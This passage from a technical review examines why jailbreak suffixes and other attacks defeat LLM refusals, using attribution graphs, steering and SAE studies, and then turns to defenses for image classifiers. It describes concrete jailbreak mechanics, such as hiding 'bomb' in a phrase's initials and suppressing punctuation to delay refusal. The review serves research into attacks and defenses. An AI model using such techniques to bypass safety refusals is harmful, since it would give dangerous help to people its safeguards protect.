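In the earlier example with two axes, moving from $(4, 1)$ to $(2, 4)$ is a push of 2 and an orthogonal shift of 3. The table gives the results of a regression that includes all three measurements and their interactions. A positive number means transfer becomes more likely as the measurement rises.

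| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 68.8% | 49.5% | 59.2% | 19.4% |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. For Qwen, a suffix push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by $e^{3.05}$, or about 21, if the other measurements are average. That would raise a 5% chance of success to about 53%. The push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's starting alignment mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, sometimes raising the odds of success and sometimes lowering them.

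The first two rows may describe the same thing. The alignment left after adding a suffix equals the starting alignment minus the suffix's push, so it is low when the starting alignment is low or the push is strong. Both make transfer more likely, as we'd expect if success depends mainly on how much of the refusal signal is left. This could also explain why starting alignment predicted success only in Vicuna when tested alone. A request with high starting alignment leaves more room for a suffix to push it down, so the two effects can offset each other.

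Similar meaning was a much weaker predictor. A suffix optimized for one request was somewhat more likely to work on another if the model represented the two requests similarly, but this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in every model.

The researchers fitted the regression to the same attacks it describes, so it isn't a prediction made in advance. In one test, they had a language model reword each request ten times, then checked whether versions more aligned with refusal were harder to jailbreak. The correlation had the expected sign but was only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, so alignment explained about 1% and 3% of the variation. Rewording may change other things that affect success, but a request's starting alignment does not appear to have a strong effect by itself.

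### Real feature or artifact?

Finding that a suffix lowers the refusal signal doesn't settle whether it exploits a pattern in the data or an artifact of one model. An attack that changes a classifier's label from "cat" to "dog" has to lower the score for "cat", and this is true of both PGD's transferable perturbations and Nakkiran's non-transferable ones. Separately trained chat models probably all have some internal signal for refusal, because their developers trained them to refuse similar requests. The open question is whether a particular suffix lowers that signal in many models or only in the one it was made for.

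In the image debate, transfer between networks was the main evidence for shared patterns. For suffixes, this evidence is uneven. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen, and that the measurements that predicted success within Qwen also predicted it for these suffixes. Suffixes made for Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2, and none of the measurements had a significant effect, probably because there were so few successes.

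The two models could share a weakness even though transfer between them differs by direction. Llama 3.2 is harder to jailbreak, so a suffix that succeeds on it may be strong enough to succeed on Qwen too, while one that is just strong enough for Qwen may fail on Llama. The size of a change similarly affects transfer between image models. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes. If many kinds of unusual text can jailbreak Qwen, a suffix's success there is weak evidence that the two models share a specific pattern.

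A suffix that works on many requests within one model exploits something general about how that model handles requests, but this could still be an artifact of the model's attention, so the suffix's success doesn't help decide between the explanations. The rank correlation of 0.55 also comes from comparing suffixes within a single model, so it doesn't show that a suffix that dominates attention in one model will do so in another.

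A version of the relabeling experiment would be a more direct test. Researchers could train a new classifier to predict a model's responses to harmful requests with suffixes that make it answer and harmless requests with suffixes that make it refuse. If the classifier learned from the visible requests, it would predict that the model answers ordinary harmful requests and refuses ordinary harmless ones. If it sorted ordinary requests correctly, the suffixes would have to contain patterns that also distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones in normal text.

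## Can jailbreaks be traced to particular features and circuits?

A weaker refusal signal shows that a jailbreak has affected refusal, but not which earlier steps in the model weakened the signal. To find those steps, researchers work backward from the model's reply, one feature at a time. Anthropic did this for a single jailbreak in 2025 and got a fairly convincing explanation. Three studies from 2026 looked for the responsible features in larger sets of prompts and found more mixed evidence.

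### How attribution graphs work

An attribution graph maps the features that led a model to produce a particular token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons that process the information at each token. Unlike an SAE, it uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace neurons as steps in the computation. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

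For each prompt, the researchers then build a graph in four steps.

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and the active features.
2. Add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the computation the features miss.
3. Hold the attention patterns and error nodes fixed, and estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.
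4. Remove the features and links that matter little, and group similar features by hand.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, write the contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ as

$$w_{ij} \approx a_i \,\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the first feature's activation and $u_j$ is the total input to the second. If the first feature is active at 2, and each extra unit of it raises the second feature's input by 0.3, it contributes 0.6.

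The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs by changing groups of features in Haiku itself, and they named and grouped the features before seeing the results. Some of these tests were almost certain to succeed, because the method forces features in the early layers to respond as the graph predicts, so the researchers relied most on changes in the model's output. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

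### A jailbreak that hides one word

When asked directly how to make a bomb, Haiku refuses with a sentence beginning "I". In the graph for that word, "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate "making a bomb" features, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those activate more general features for harmful requests and refusals, which promote the "I".

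The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the initials of an innocent phrase, then told Haiku to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, gave a sentence of general information, then wrote "However" and refused to continue.

The graph suggested that Haiku hadn't worked out the hidden word at all, rather than working it out and failing to treat it as harmful. Features for taking initials combined with each word of the phrase to promote one or more letters, and the letters formed the word only in the output. Haiku also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the word, which would be odd if it had already represented the concept.

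After Haiku had written the word "bomb", the features for bombs were active, but the features for harmful requests were only weakly active. The two most likely candidates for harmful-request features reached about 30% and 10% of their level on the direct request. The "making a bomb" features became active only when Haiku restated the task in its reply. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had represented a bomb and a request for instructions but hadn't yet connected them.

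To test this, they activated one of the "making a bomb" features as soon as Haiku had written the word. The harmful-request features responded, and Haiku could then refuse immediately. They also tried features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts, at a range of strengths, but refusal never became the most likely reply and its probability reached only 6%. This comparison makes the explanation much more convincing because it rules out the possibility that activating any bomb-related feature would have worked. However, they activated the successful feature at ten times the level it later reached naturally, so the test doesn't show that the missing connection would have been enough at ordinary strength.

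The graph also linked the late refusal to features for the start of a new sentence, which combined with the harmful-request features to promote "However". When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and kept attention fixed, Haiku mostly refused directly, without the "However", but it kept complying when they let attention change too. The features therefore affect refusal mainly through attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

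This finding led to the prediction that if Haiku can refuse only when it starts a new sentence, telling it to leave out punctuation should delay the refusal. That instruction did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective, so the evidence for this one jailbreak comes from both intervention and prediction.

The suffixes in the previous section weaken a refusal signal that the request would otherwise produce. In this jailbreak, the signal was weak because the model recognized the request too late. This fits NIST's description of jailbreaks that put a request in a form the safety training did not cover.

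Lindsey and colleagues found a possible reason for such gaps. Features for specific dangers responded mostly to ordinary text, while general harmful-request features responded mostly to conversations with an assistant. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. They suggest that models learn about many kinds of harm in initial training, and that later training connects these to a general feature for harmful requests. A jailbreak might succeed by describing a danger in a way that doesn't activate this connection.

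### A refusal with a different cause

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how easy it is to overgeneralize an explanation. The researchers had also tried spelling out the word with spaces between the letters, and Haiku refused. They expected this prompt to fall between the direct request and the successful jailbreak.

The graph contained no features specific to *making* a bomb. The features for "bomb" connected directly to the features for harmful requests, which suggested that the verb had little effect on refusal. When the researchers replaced "make" with "detect", Haiku refused this harmless request too, writing that it does not give advice about creating explosives. It answered the same request in full when they hid it in the initials of the original phrase. Haiku had been more likely to refuse when the word was spelled with spaces than when asked directly.

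The graph led to a surprising prediction that proved correct, but it did not show why the spaced letters triggered a refusal. Most of the input to the early harmful-request features came from error nodes. The researchers speculate that spaced letters resemble jailbreaks Haiku had learned to refuse, but they found no feature that confirmed this.

The researchers also found that their published examples made some features look more specific than they are. One feature seemed to concern making bombs, but it responded more strongly to a username containing "bombay" than to a question about how to make a bomb. An explanation that relies on feature names can therefore be wrong even when the links between the features are right.

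### Comparing graphs across many attacks

Wagle and colleagues tried to replace this manual work with measurements that a program could make for any attack. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023, on 30 pairs of prompts, each containing a harmless prompt and an attack, such as role-play or a sudden change of topic. Four of the attacks succeeded. For each pair, they matched the features in the two prompts' graphs and calculated four measures of how the graphs differed.

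| Measure | What changes under attack | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | Share of features with no match | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | Number of features that become much weaker | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | Number of new features | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | Strength of the 20 strongest paths | 0.461 | 0.010 |

A path's strength is the product of the contributions along it. Path rerouting is the average relative change in that strength:

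$$R(p) = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}}(p) - A_{\text{clean}}(p)|}{A_{\text{clean}}(p)}.$$

A path with contributions of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If the attack lowers the second contribution to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05 and the rerouting is 0.75. Despite its name, the measure shows only that the original path became stronger or weaker, not that the model used another path.

Path rerouting was the only measure that clearly correlated with success. Multiplying its p-value by four, to correct for testing four measures, gives 0.04, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. But there were only four successes, so the result could have been very different if one or two attacks had gone differently, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.72.

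The correlation came mostly from 11 attacks that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one. All four successes were in this group and scored at least 0.88, while the group's seven failures scored at most 0.67. If rerouting were unrelated to success, the four successes would have the four highest scores only once in 330 times. But the researchers put this group together after seeing the results and moved one successful attack into it from another category, so the evidence is weaker than those odds suggest.

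The choice of prompts is a more basic problem. In one pair, the harmless prompt is about cooking techniques, and the attack moves from cooking to explosives. The two graphs would differ even without a jailbreak, because their topics differ. Comparing the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak, as Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery did, separates the effect of the attack from that of the topic.

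It's also doubtful whether the features describe this model well. On ten samples, the stand-in's output differed from Llama's by 0.0014 with error nodes and by 46.96 without them, where zero means identical predictions. Wagle and colleagues cite this as support for including error nodes, but error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so a close match is almost guaranteed. The 46.96 figure is more informative because it suggests that the features alone reproduce very little of what the model does. The graphs also cover at most ten of the model's 32 layers.

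For each of the four successful attacks, Wagle and colleagues then set the three features that had increased most to zero. None of these interventions brought back a refusal. The paper's abstract says that targeted interventions improved robustness and that the experiments covered several models, but the paper reports experiments on only one model and no intervention that worked.

An appendix describes another 500 pairs of harmless prompts and attacks, in which 42 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting was exactly zero for every pair. The harmless prompts and the attacks were about unrelated topics, so their graphs had almost no paths in common, and the program recorded zero when it had nothing to compare. The larger set therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the original correlation. It shows that the measure requires a closely related harmless prompt for each attack, which someone monitoring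 a real system wouldn't usually have.

### Amplifying features to break a refusal

In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) amplified features to see whether the model would give more harmful answers, rather than removing features to stop an attack.

Researchers studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, using 265 prompts from 14 categories of harm, each paired with an unsafe answer. Another language model extracted harmful concepts from each answer, and the researchers found the prompt tokens whose activations pointed in similar directions. They then used SAEs to find the features active on those tokens in all 26 of Gemma's layers. They grouped these features in three different ways and amplified the top three in each group while Gemma answered. A language model scored the harmfulness of each resulting answer from 1 to 5.

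Amplifying the features made the answer more harmful in 17.4% of 10,306 trials, mostly when the features came from layers 14 to 25. Of the answers that originally scored 1, 4.8% rose to 4 or 5. Features from a single token worked about as well as features from all the relevant tokens. When the researchers amplified the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts, the answer became more harmful only 6.0% of the time. They concluded that the features are largely specific to the prompt.

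The comparison with harmless rewrites doesn't quite support this, because a harmless prompt gives the model little opportunity to write something harmful, whichever features the researchers amplify. The comparison shows that the prompt matters. To test whether the choice of features also matters, the researchers would have to amplify other features on the same harmful prompts, and they don't report doing so.

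Amplifying features may simply have disrupted the model enough to interfere with refusal. This is a serious concern because some of the features Das and colleagues amplified seem unrelated to the prompts. On one prompt about self-harm, the score rose from 1 to 5 when they amplified features labeled as descriptions of physical appearance, urban development, and betrayal between characters. On a prompt about financial crime, the effective features concerned weather forecasts, graphics code, and mathematical scales. Das and colleagues think most of these features have some link to the prompt's category.

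Their own baseline supports the same conclusion. It adds a three-token suffix designed to change as many SAE features as possible at layer 16, whatever those features represent. This produced 26 answers with the highest harmfulness score, compared with 17 for the feature groups. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the baseline covered all 265 prompts, while the grouping methods left out prompts for which they found no suitable features. Even so, the results give little reason to think that careful feature selection was necessary.

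The layer result may not extend to other models either. On the larger Gemma-2-9B-IT, amplification had little effect, and that effect was larger at layers 9 and 20 than at layer 31.

### Why experiments need random directions

Suppose steering along a "harmful request" feature stops 60% of jailbreaks. If steering just as strongly in a random direction stops 50%, most of the effect comes from disturbing the model, and the feature can account for at most 10 percentage points. Random vectors stopped many jailbreaks in Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's experiments.

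Disturbing a model's activations can also break refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a 2026 audit of six models, steering Qwen 14B toward "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 42%, although self-awareness has no obvious connection to harm. The effect correlated with the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction. Overlap doesn't seem to be the whole cause, though. Removing the refusal direction from a steering vector doesn't fully restore safety, according to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026).

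When the intervention uses SAE features, a suitable control is to intervene on the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers. *CorrSteer* (2025) used this control when steering a model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With random features, accuracy was 28.7% on four-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%, and 6.3% when the model could answer freely instead of having to pick a letter. Amplifying arbitrary features can evidently do a lot of damage, so the lack of this control in Das and colleagues' experiment matters.

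### Reversing the shift from a suffix

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, did include random directions and avoided SAEs. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as refusing and providing help with biological weapons, and had language models write 1,000 short stories for each concept in each pair. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories to get one direction per pair.

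The researchers then generated adversarial suffixes for 520 harmful requests and compared the activations at the last token before the answer, with and without the suffix. In all three models they tested, the suffixes moved the activations toward the unsafe side of many safety concepts. For each model, they took the five directions with the largest shifts in one late layer and pushed the activations $h$ back along each of them:

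$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,v.$$

The direction $v$ has length one, so $\alpha = 0.5$ adds a vector half as long as the activations. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers at that strength, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No suffix | With suffix | Suffix, pushed along the five directions | Suffix, pushed in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
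| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.053 | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

For Qwen, steering reversed 87% of the increase the suffixes caused, while random directions reversed 29%. For Llama, the figures were 48% and 3%. Gemma hardly changed, but the suffixes hadn't worked well on it.

The suffixes shifted the average activations' cosine similarity with these directions by about 0.2 at most, so the fairest test uses a shift of about that size. Adding a vector with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves a cosine similarity of zero to 0.45, more than twice that. But $\alpha = 0.25$ moves it to only 0.24, and at that strength Qwen's score still fell to 0.215, compared with 0.482 for random directions. The reversal also left ordinary behavior almost intact, with no model refusing more than 0.6% of the time on 100 harmless prompts. Of the three 2026 studies, this one provides by far the best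 evidence that an attack acts on the directions the researchers identified.

It is less clear that those directions represent the concepts they are named after. In Qwen, six directions account for 64% of the variation among the 1,036 concept vectors, and the most important one broadly separates good from bad. A suffix that shifts this shared direction will also shift many of the named concepts. In Llama, the ten largest shifts included guilt to innocence and inclusive to exclusive design, alongside concepts more obviously related to safety. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading for one concept may come from a related one.

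The random control can't settle this. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction. The random vectors therefore have almost no component along the few directions that most concepts share. The researchers also picked the best five of 1,036 directions on the same prompts they used for testing, but did no such selection for the random directions. A harder test would choose the directions on one set of prompts, test them on another, and compare them with concept vectors unrelated to safety. It could also include the ordinary refusal direction, to see whether the named concepts add anything to it.

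### How reliable are sparse features under attack?

Attribution graphs and SAE experiments depend on features having a stable meaning when the input is unusual. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by attacking the SAE's description of a text instead of the model's answer. Their attack could replace or add only one token. They measured what share of the most active features stayed the same:

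$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k},$$

where $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features for the original text and $I_k(z')$ is the set for the changed one.

One token was enough to reduce the overlap to between 20% and 30%. The attack could also nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text. The researchers succeeded in switching off particular features in about 90% of attempts. Even replacing a word with a synonym, with no attempt to mislead the SAE, changed about 30% of the active features, though it never switched the individual features they were tracking on or off.

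An attack can greatly change a prompt's SAE features even if the model still represents the prompt's main property in much the same way. Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one property directly from the model's activations. The attacks raised the rate at which the probes missed the property by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by 0 to 2.3 points for harmful requests.

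This doesn't show that probes would withstand an attacker. The researchers designed the changes to mislead the SAE, and an attack designed to mislead a probe might do much better. But the result weakens the evidence from studies that count the features that appear or disappear under attack. Some features may appear or disappear because the SAE is sensitive to wording, with little effect on the model's behavior. The researchers expect transcoders to have the same weakness but didn't test any.

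A feature can also be missing from the dictionary. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. If the same is true of language models, a rare feature that matters for a particular jailbreak might appear only in the SAE's reconstruction error. When the same researchers tested targeted edits to real models, SAEs held close to their random starting directions scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72, so passing a steering test doesn't prove that a feature is real.

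For a concept researchers can specify in advance, simpler methods often work at least as well. Scherbakov and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AxBench, in which directions calculated from labeled examples could outperform SAE features at both detecting concepts and steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) argues that the problem is partly how researchers choose the features. One clear advantage of SAEs and transcoders is that they can reveal a step nobody thought to look for. In the Haiku case, few people would have thought to look for a feature that marks new sentences. Researchers could reasonably combine the methods by using the graph to find a hypothesis and a simpler tool to test it.

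### When removing a feature changes nothing

Backup pathways make failed interventions hard to interpret. If two groups of features can each make a model comply, the model still complies when either group alone is removed, even though both take part in the attack. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways in almost every prompt they examined, including the jailbreak, where some features promoted compliance while others promoted refusal.

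Wagle and colleagues suggest that such redundancy explains why removing three features never stopped an attack. They mention preliminary signs that related features became more active to compensate, but they don't report the data. A simpler possibility is that these were the wrong features to remove, since they made up only about 15% of the new activity and the researchers chose them for how much they had increased, not for their effect on the answer. The responsible features may also lie in layers that the graphs didn't cover.

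To tell these explanations apart, researchers could remove larger and larger groups of features and measure whether other features become more active in response. They would also need to remove random groups of the same size, because removing enough features of any kind will eventually stop the model from giving a coherent answer, harmful or not.

Adding a missing signal avoids part of this problem. Haiku refused when the researchers activated the "making a bomb" feature early, and they didn't have to find and remove every pathway that promoted compliance.

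## Has diagnosis produced better defenses for image models?

Adversarial training already gives image models some protection without explaining why attacks work, so a diagnosis has helped only if a defense based on it beats the best defense made without it. The comparison has to use adaptive attacks, and the two defenses should require about the same amount of computing and lose about the same accuracy on ordinary images. By that standard, no diagnosis has clearly improved protection against imperceptible noise. The most successful defense based on a diagnosis deals with written labels that make CLIP misclassify images. Researchers found the parts of the model that process text in images and switched them off.

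### The defense to beat

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 model classified 73.71% of images correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, and 93.68% of unaltered images. The network that Mądry and colleagues released scores 44.04% under attack on the same list. Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under attack, which seems to be the highest figure so far, and 95.76% on unaltered images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% for a model with one billion parameters trained on one billion images.

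All these models use adversarial training, and much of the progress has come from scale. A smaller model that Wu and colleagues trained only on real CIFAR-10 images scored 56.9% under PGD, compared with 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images came from an image generator. Training their largest model five times as long added 2.8 points under AutoAttack.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, because each one includes a ten-step attack. Their best model, which tops RobustBench, trained on 300 million generated images and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% regardless of scale. People also scored about 90% on the attacked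 images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label. Even with unlimited data, matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used. Scaling is therefore unlikely to close the gap of about 15 percentage points between that model and people, but a good diagnosis might.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than normally trained models of the same or a similar design. The best recent models seem to lose less. The leader on RobustBench is only about one point less accurate than the normally trained network on that list, but it is also larger and was trained on far more images.

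Mądry and colleagues derived adversarial training from an optimization problem, two years before Ilyas and colleagues proposed their account of robust and non-robust features.

### What adversarial training does to internal features

Adversarial training makes internal features easier for people to recognize, though it wasn't designed to. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues altered an image to raise a single activation near the output. With an adversarially trained network, this produced recognizable shapes and textures, even when the starting image was random, whereas with a normally trained network the result mostly looked like noise.

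Allen-Zhu and Li offered a mathematical explanation in *Feature Purification* (2020). They studied a network with one hidden layer, on data in which each input is a combination of a few features from a long list. They proved that after ordinary training, a neuron's weights point mostly toward one feature but also contain a small amount of very many others:

$$w \approx v_j + \sum_{k \ne j} c_k v_k, \qquad |c_k| \ll 1.$$

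Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.05 on each of 1,600 others. An ordinary input might have four of those others active at strength 1, with random signs, which typically shifts the neuron by about 0.1. An attacker who changes all 1,600 by just 0.025, each in the direction that helps the attack, shifts it by 2, twice the effect of the neuron's own feature at full strength. Adversarial training removes most of this mixture of small weights and leaves the main feature in place, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li call it purification.

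The mechanism resembles interference, but in the basic version of their model the features are at right angles and don't outnumber the dimensions. The weakness comes from what each neuron learned to respond to, not from too many features sharing too few dimensions, so adding dimensions to a network would not necessarily remove it. It is uncertain how far this applies to deep networks, where Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training had mixed effects on features.

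*CIFS* reports a related pattern in the channels of adversarially trained image networks. When a class resists attack well, as "automobile" does, the most active channels tend to have the largest weights for that class. This suggests that correcting the channels directly could be a defense.

### Cleaning up the activations

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, started from the observation that a perturbation too faint to see in the picture produces obvious noise in a network's internal feature maps. They inserted blocks that smooth those maps. The version that worked best replaces the activations $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to similar ones:

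$$y_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j s(x_i, x_j)\, x_j, \qquad z_i = x_i + W y_i.$$

Here $s$ measures similarity and $C$ makes the weights add up to 1. Averaging can also erase useful detail, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The block therefore adds the original activations back and learns the matrix $W$, which controls how it uses the smoothed ones.

Feature denoising, combined with adversarial training, won a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, about ten points ahead of the runner-up. Xie and colleagues also reported gains against attackers with full access to the network. Feature denoising is probably the best example of an internal observation leading to better protection against noise. However, the competition entry's lead doesn't show how much denoising added to adversarial training, and the attackers couldn't adapt to a defense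 they didn't know. The leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench don't use denoising blocks.

In 2021, Bai and colleagues proposed channel-wise activation suppression after noticing that attacked images activate a layer's channels more evenly than ordinary images do, including channels that rarely matter for the correct class. Their method adds a small classifier inside the network and multiplies each channel by that classifier's weight for the class it predicts, which turns down channels irrelevant to that class. *CIFS* similarly adjusts channels by their relevance to the likely answers. In both methods, an early wrong guess can strengthen the wrong channels, so an attacker can target that guess too. Both papers reported gains over adversarial training alone, but neither method is among the 98 defenses on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, so they lack a standard score to compare with the leaders.

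A newer method, MeanSparse, has undergone that comparison. It builds on the idea that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features. Small variations of an activation around its average should matter little for ordinary images, but an attack may depend on them. MeanSparse therefore removes them from a network that has already had adversarial training:

$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \tau, \\ a & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

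where $\mu$ is a channel's average activation and $\tau$ is a threshold. If the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.3, activations of 1.8 and 2.2 both become 2, while 2.5 stays as it is.

This step also makes the gradient zero inside the flat region, because slightly changing an activation there doesn't change the output. PGD then has no gradient to follow. An adaptive attack gets around this by running the network normally but computing the gradient as if the step were smooth. RobustBench lists results for both kinds of attack, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from its separate list for that dataset.

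| Adversarially trained network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to improve the network until someone adapted the attack, and then the network did slightly worse than it had without MeanSparse. Bunzel still lists the first model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, although RobustBench had already recorded the lower figure. Small variations may still be harmful, since the adapted attacks may work by pushing activations past the threshold or by using other features.

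Another defense on the list keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a more persistent search. A defense that disrupts gradients by altering activations can easily be mistaken for one that removes the cause of an attack.

The filtered "robust" dataset, which addresses the data, and sharpness-aware minimization, which addresses the trained model, also give almost no protection at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

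### A detector built on interpretable neurons

Some defenses try to recognize attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. In 2018, Tao and colleagues built such a detector for face recognition, called Attacks Meet Interpretability. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), the method finds "witness" neurons that respond to features people understand, such as eyes and noses. It then makes a copy of the network with these neurons strengthened and the others weakened. If the two networks disagree about a face, the detector flags the image as adversarial.

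*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found that AmI's detection rate fell to 0% on attacks aimed at any wrong label. A re-test, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), concluded that the detector is very sensitive to its settings and can catch Carlini's attack under different ones. This is weak support for the method, because an attacker could adapt to the new settings too.

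The detector also makes the doubtful assumption that a correct prediction depends on features people understand. The relabeling experiment indicates that networks also use predictive patterns people can't see. Weakening those patterns could change the network's prediction for an ordinary face and cause a false alarm. An attack that acts on the neurons for eyes or noses could go undetected.

### Switching off the heads that read text

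The defense in *Dyslexify* uses a much narrower diagnosis. It targets the attention heads that bring a written word into the class token, an extra position where CLIP's vision transformer collects its summary of the image.

The researchers first trained linear probes at every layer, some to recognize the object and others to recognize the written word. Information about the object built up gradually. The word was hard to detect in the early layers but much easier in the second half of the network, and by the end the probes recognized it with over 99% accuracy. The increases came from attention, while the MLP blocks tended to reduce what the probes could detect.

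To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to a fixed part of 10,000 photographs. They scored each head by the share of its attention to the image that fell on the text:

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)},$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t$ of image $x$. A head that puts 0.3 of its attention on text and 0.1 on the rest of the image adds 0.75 to its score. The remaining 0.6, which goes to the class token itself, doesn't count.

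They then went through the heads from the highest score down, setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero if that improved accuracy on images with misleading labels. They stopped before training-set accuracy on images without such labels fell by a full percentage point. This switched off between 8 and 29 heads, at most about a tenth of the total, and required no retraining.

The table gives results for five sizes of CLIP on a 100-class version of ImageNet. In the word-reading test, the model picks the word in a picture from a short list. The blurring column is for a simple alternative, in which a separate program finds and blurs the text in each picture before CLIP processes the picture.

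| CLIP model | Misleading label, no defense | Misleading label, heads off | Misleading label, text blurred | No label, before → after heads off | Word reading, before → after heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
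| ViT-g | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Switching off the heads recovered about 17 to 22 points of accuracy and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point. It also helped a medical version of CLIP. On one set of skin photographs, misleading text lowered accuracy at detecting melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the defense raised it to 81.4%.

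The researchers also tested whether the heads cause the errors by varying how strongly the heads attended to the image, and the attack worked better as that attention increased. The diagnosis is convincing, but blurring the text, which doesn't depend on it, protected all five models better and barely affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. Blurring requires running a text detector on every image, while switching off the heads adds no computation once it is done. Blurring is therefore the better defense where running the detector is practical.

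### Newer versions and their controls

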